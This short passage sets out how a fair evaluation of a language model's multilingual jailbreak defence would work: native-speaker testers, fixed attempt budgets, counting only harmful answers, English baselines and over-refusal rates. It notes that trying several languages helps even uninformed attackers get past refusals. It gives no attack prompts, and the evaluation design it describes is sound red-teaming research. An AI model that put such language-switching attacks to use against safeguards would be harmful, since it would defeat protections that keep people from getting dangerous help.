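In a fair test, native speakers would get a description of the defence and a fixed number of attempts per request. Testers would count only the answers that would help someone do harm. They would also run the same attacks in English for comparison and measure how often the model refuses harmless requests at the same settings. The number of attempts matters because even an uninformed attacker gains a lot from trying several languages, as Deng and colleagues found with GPT-4 and ChatGPT.
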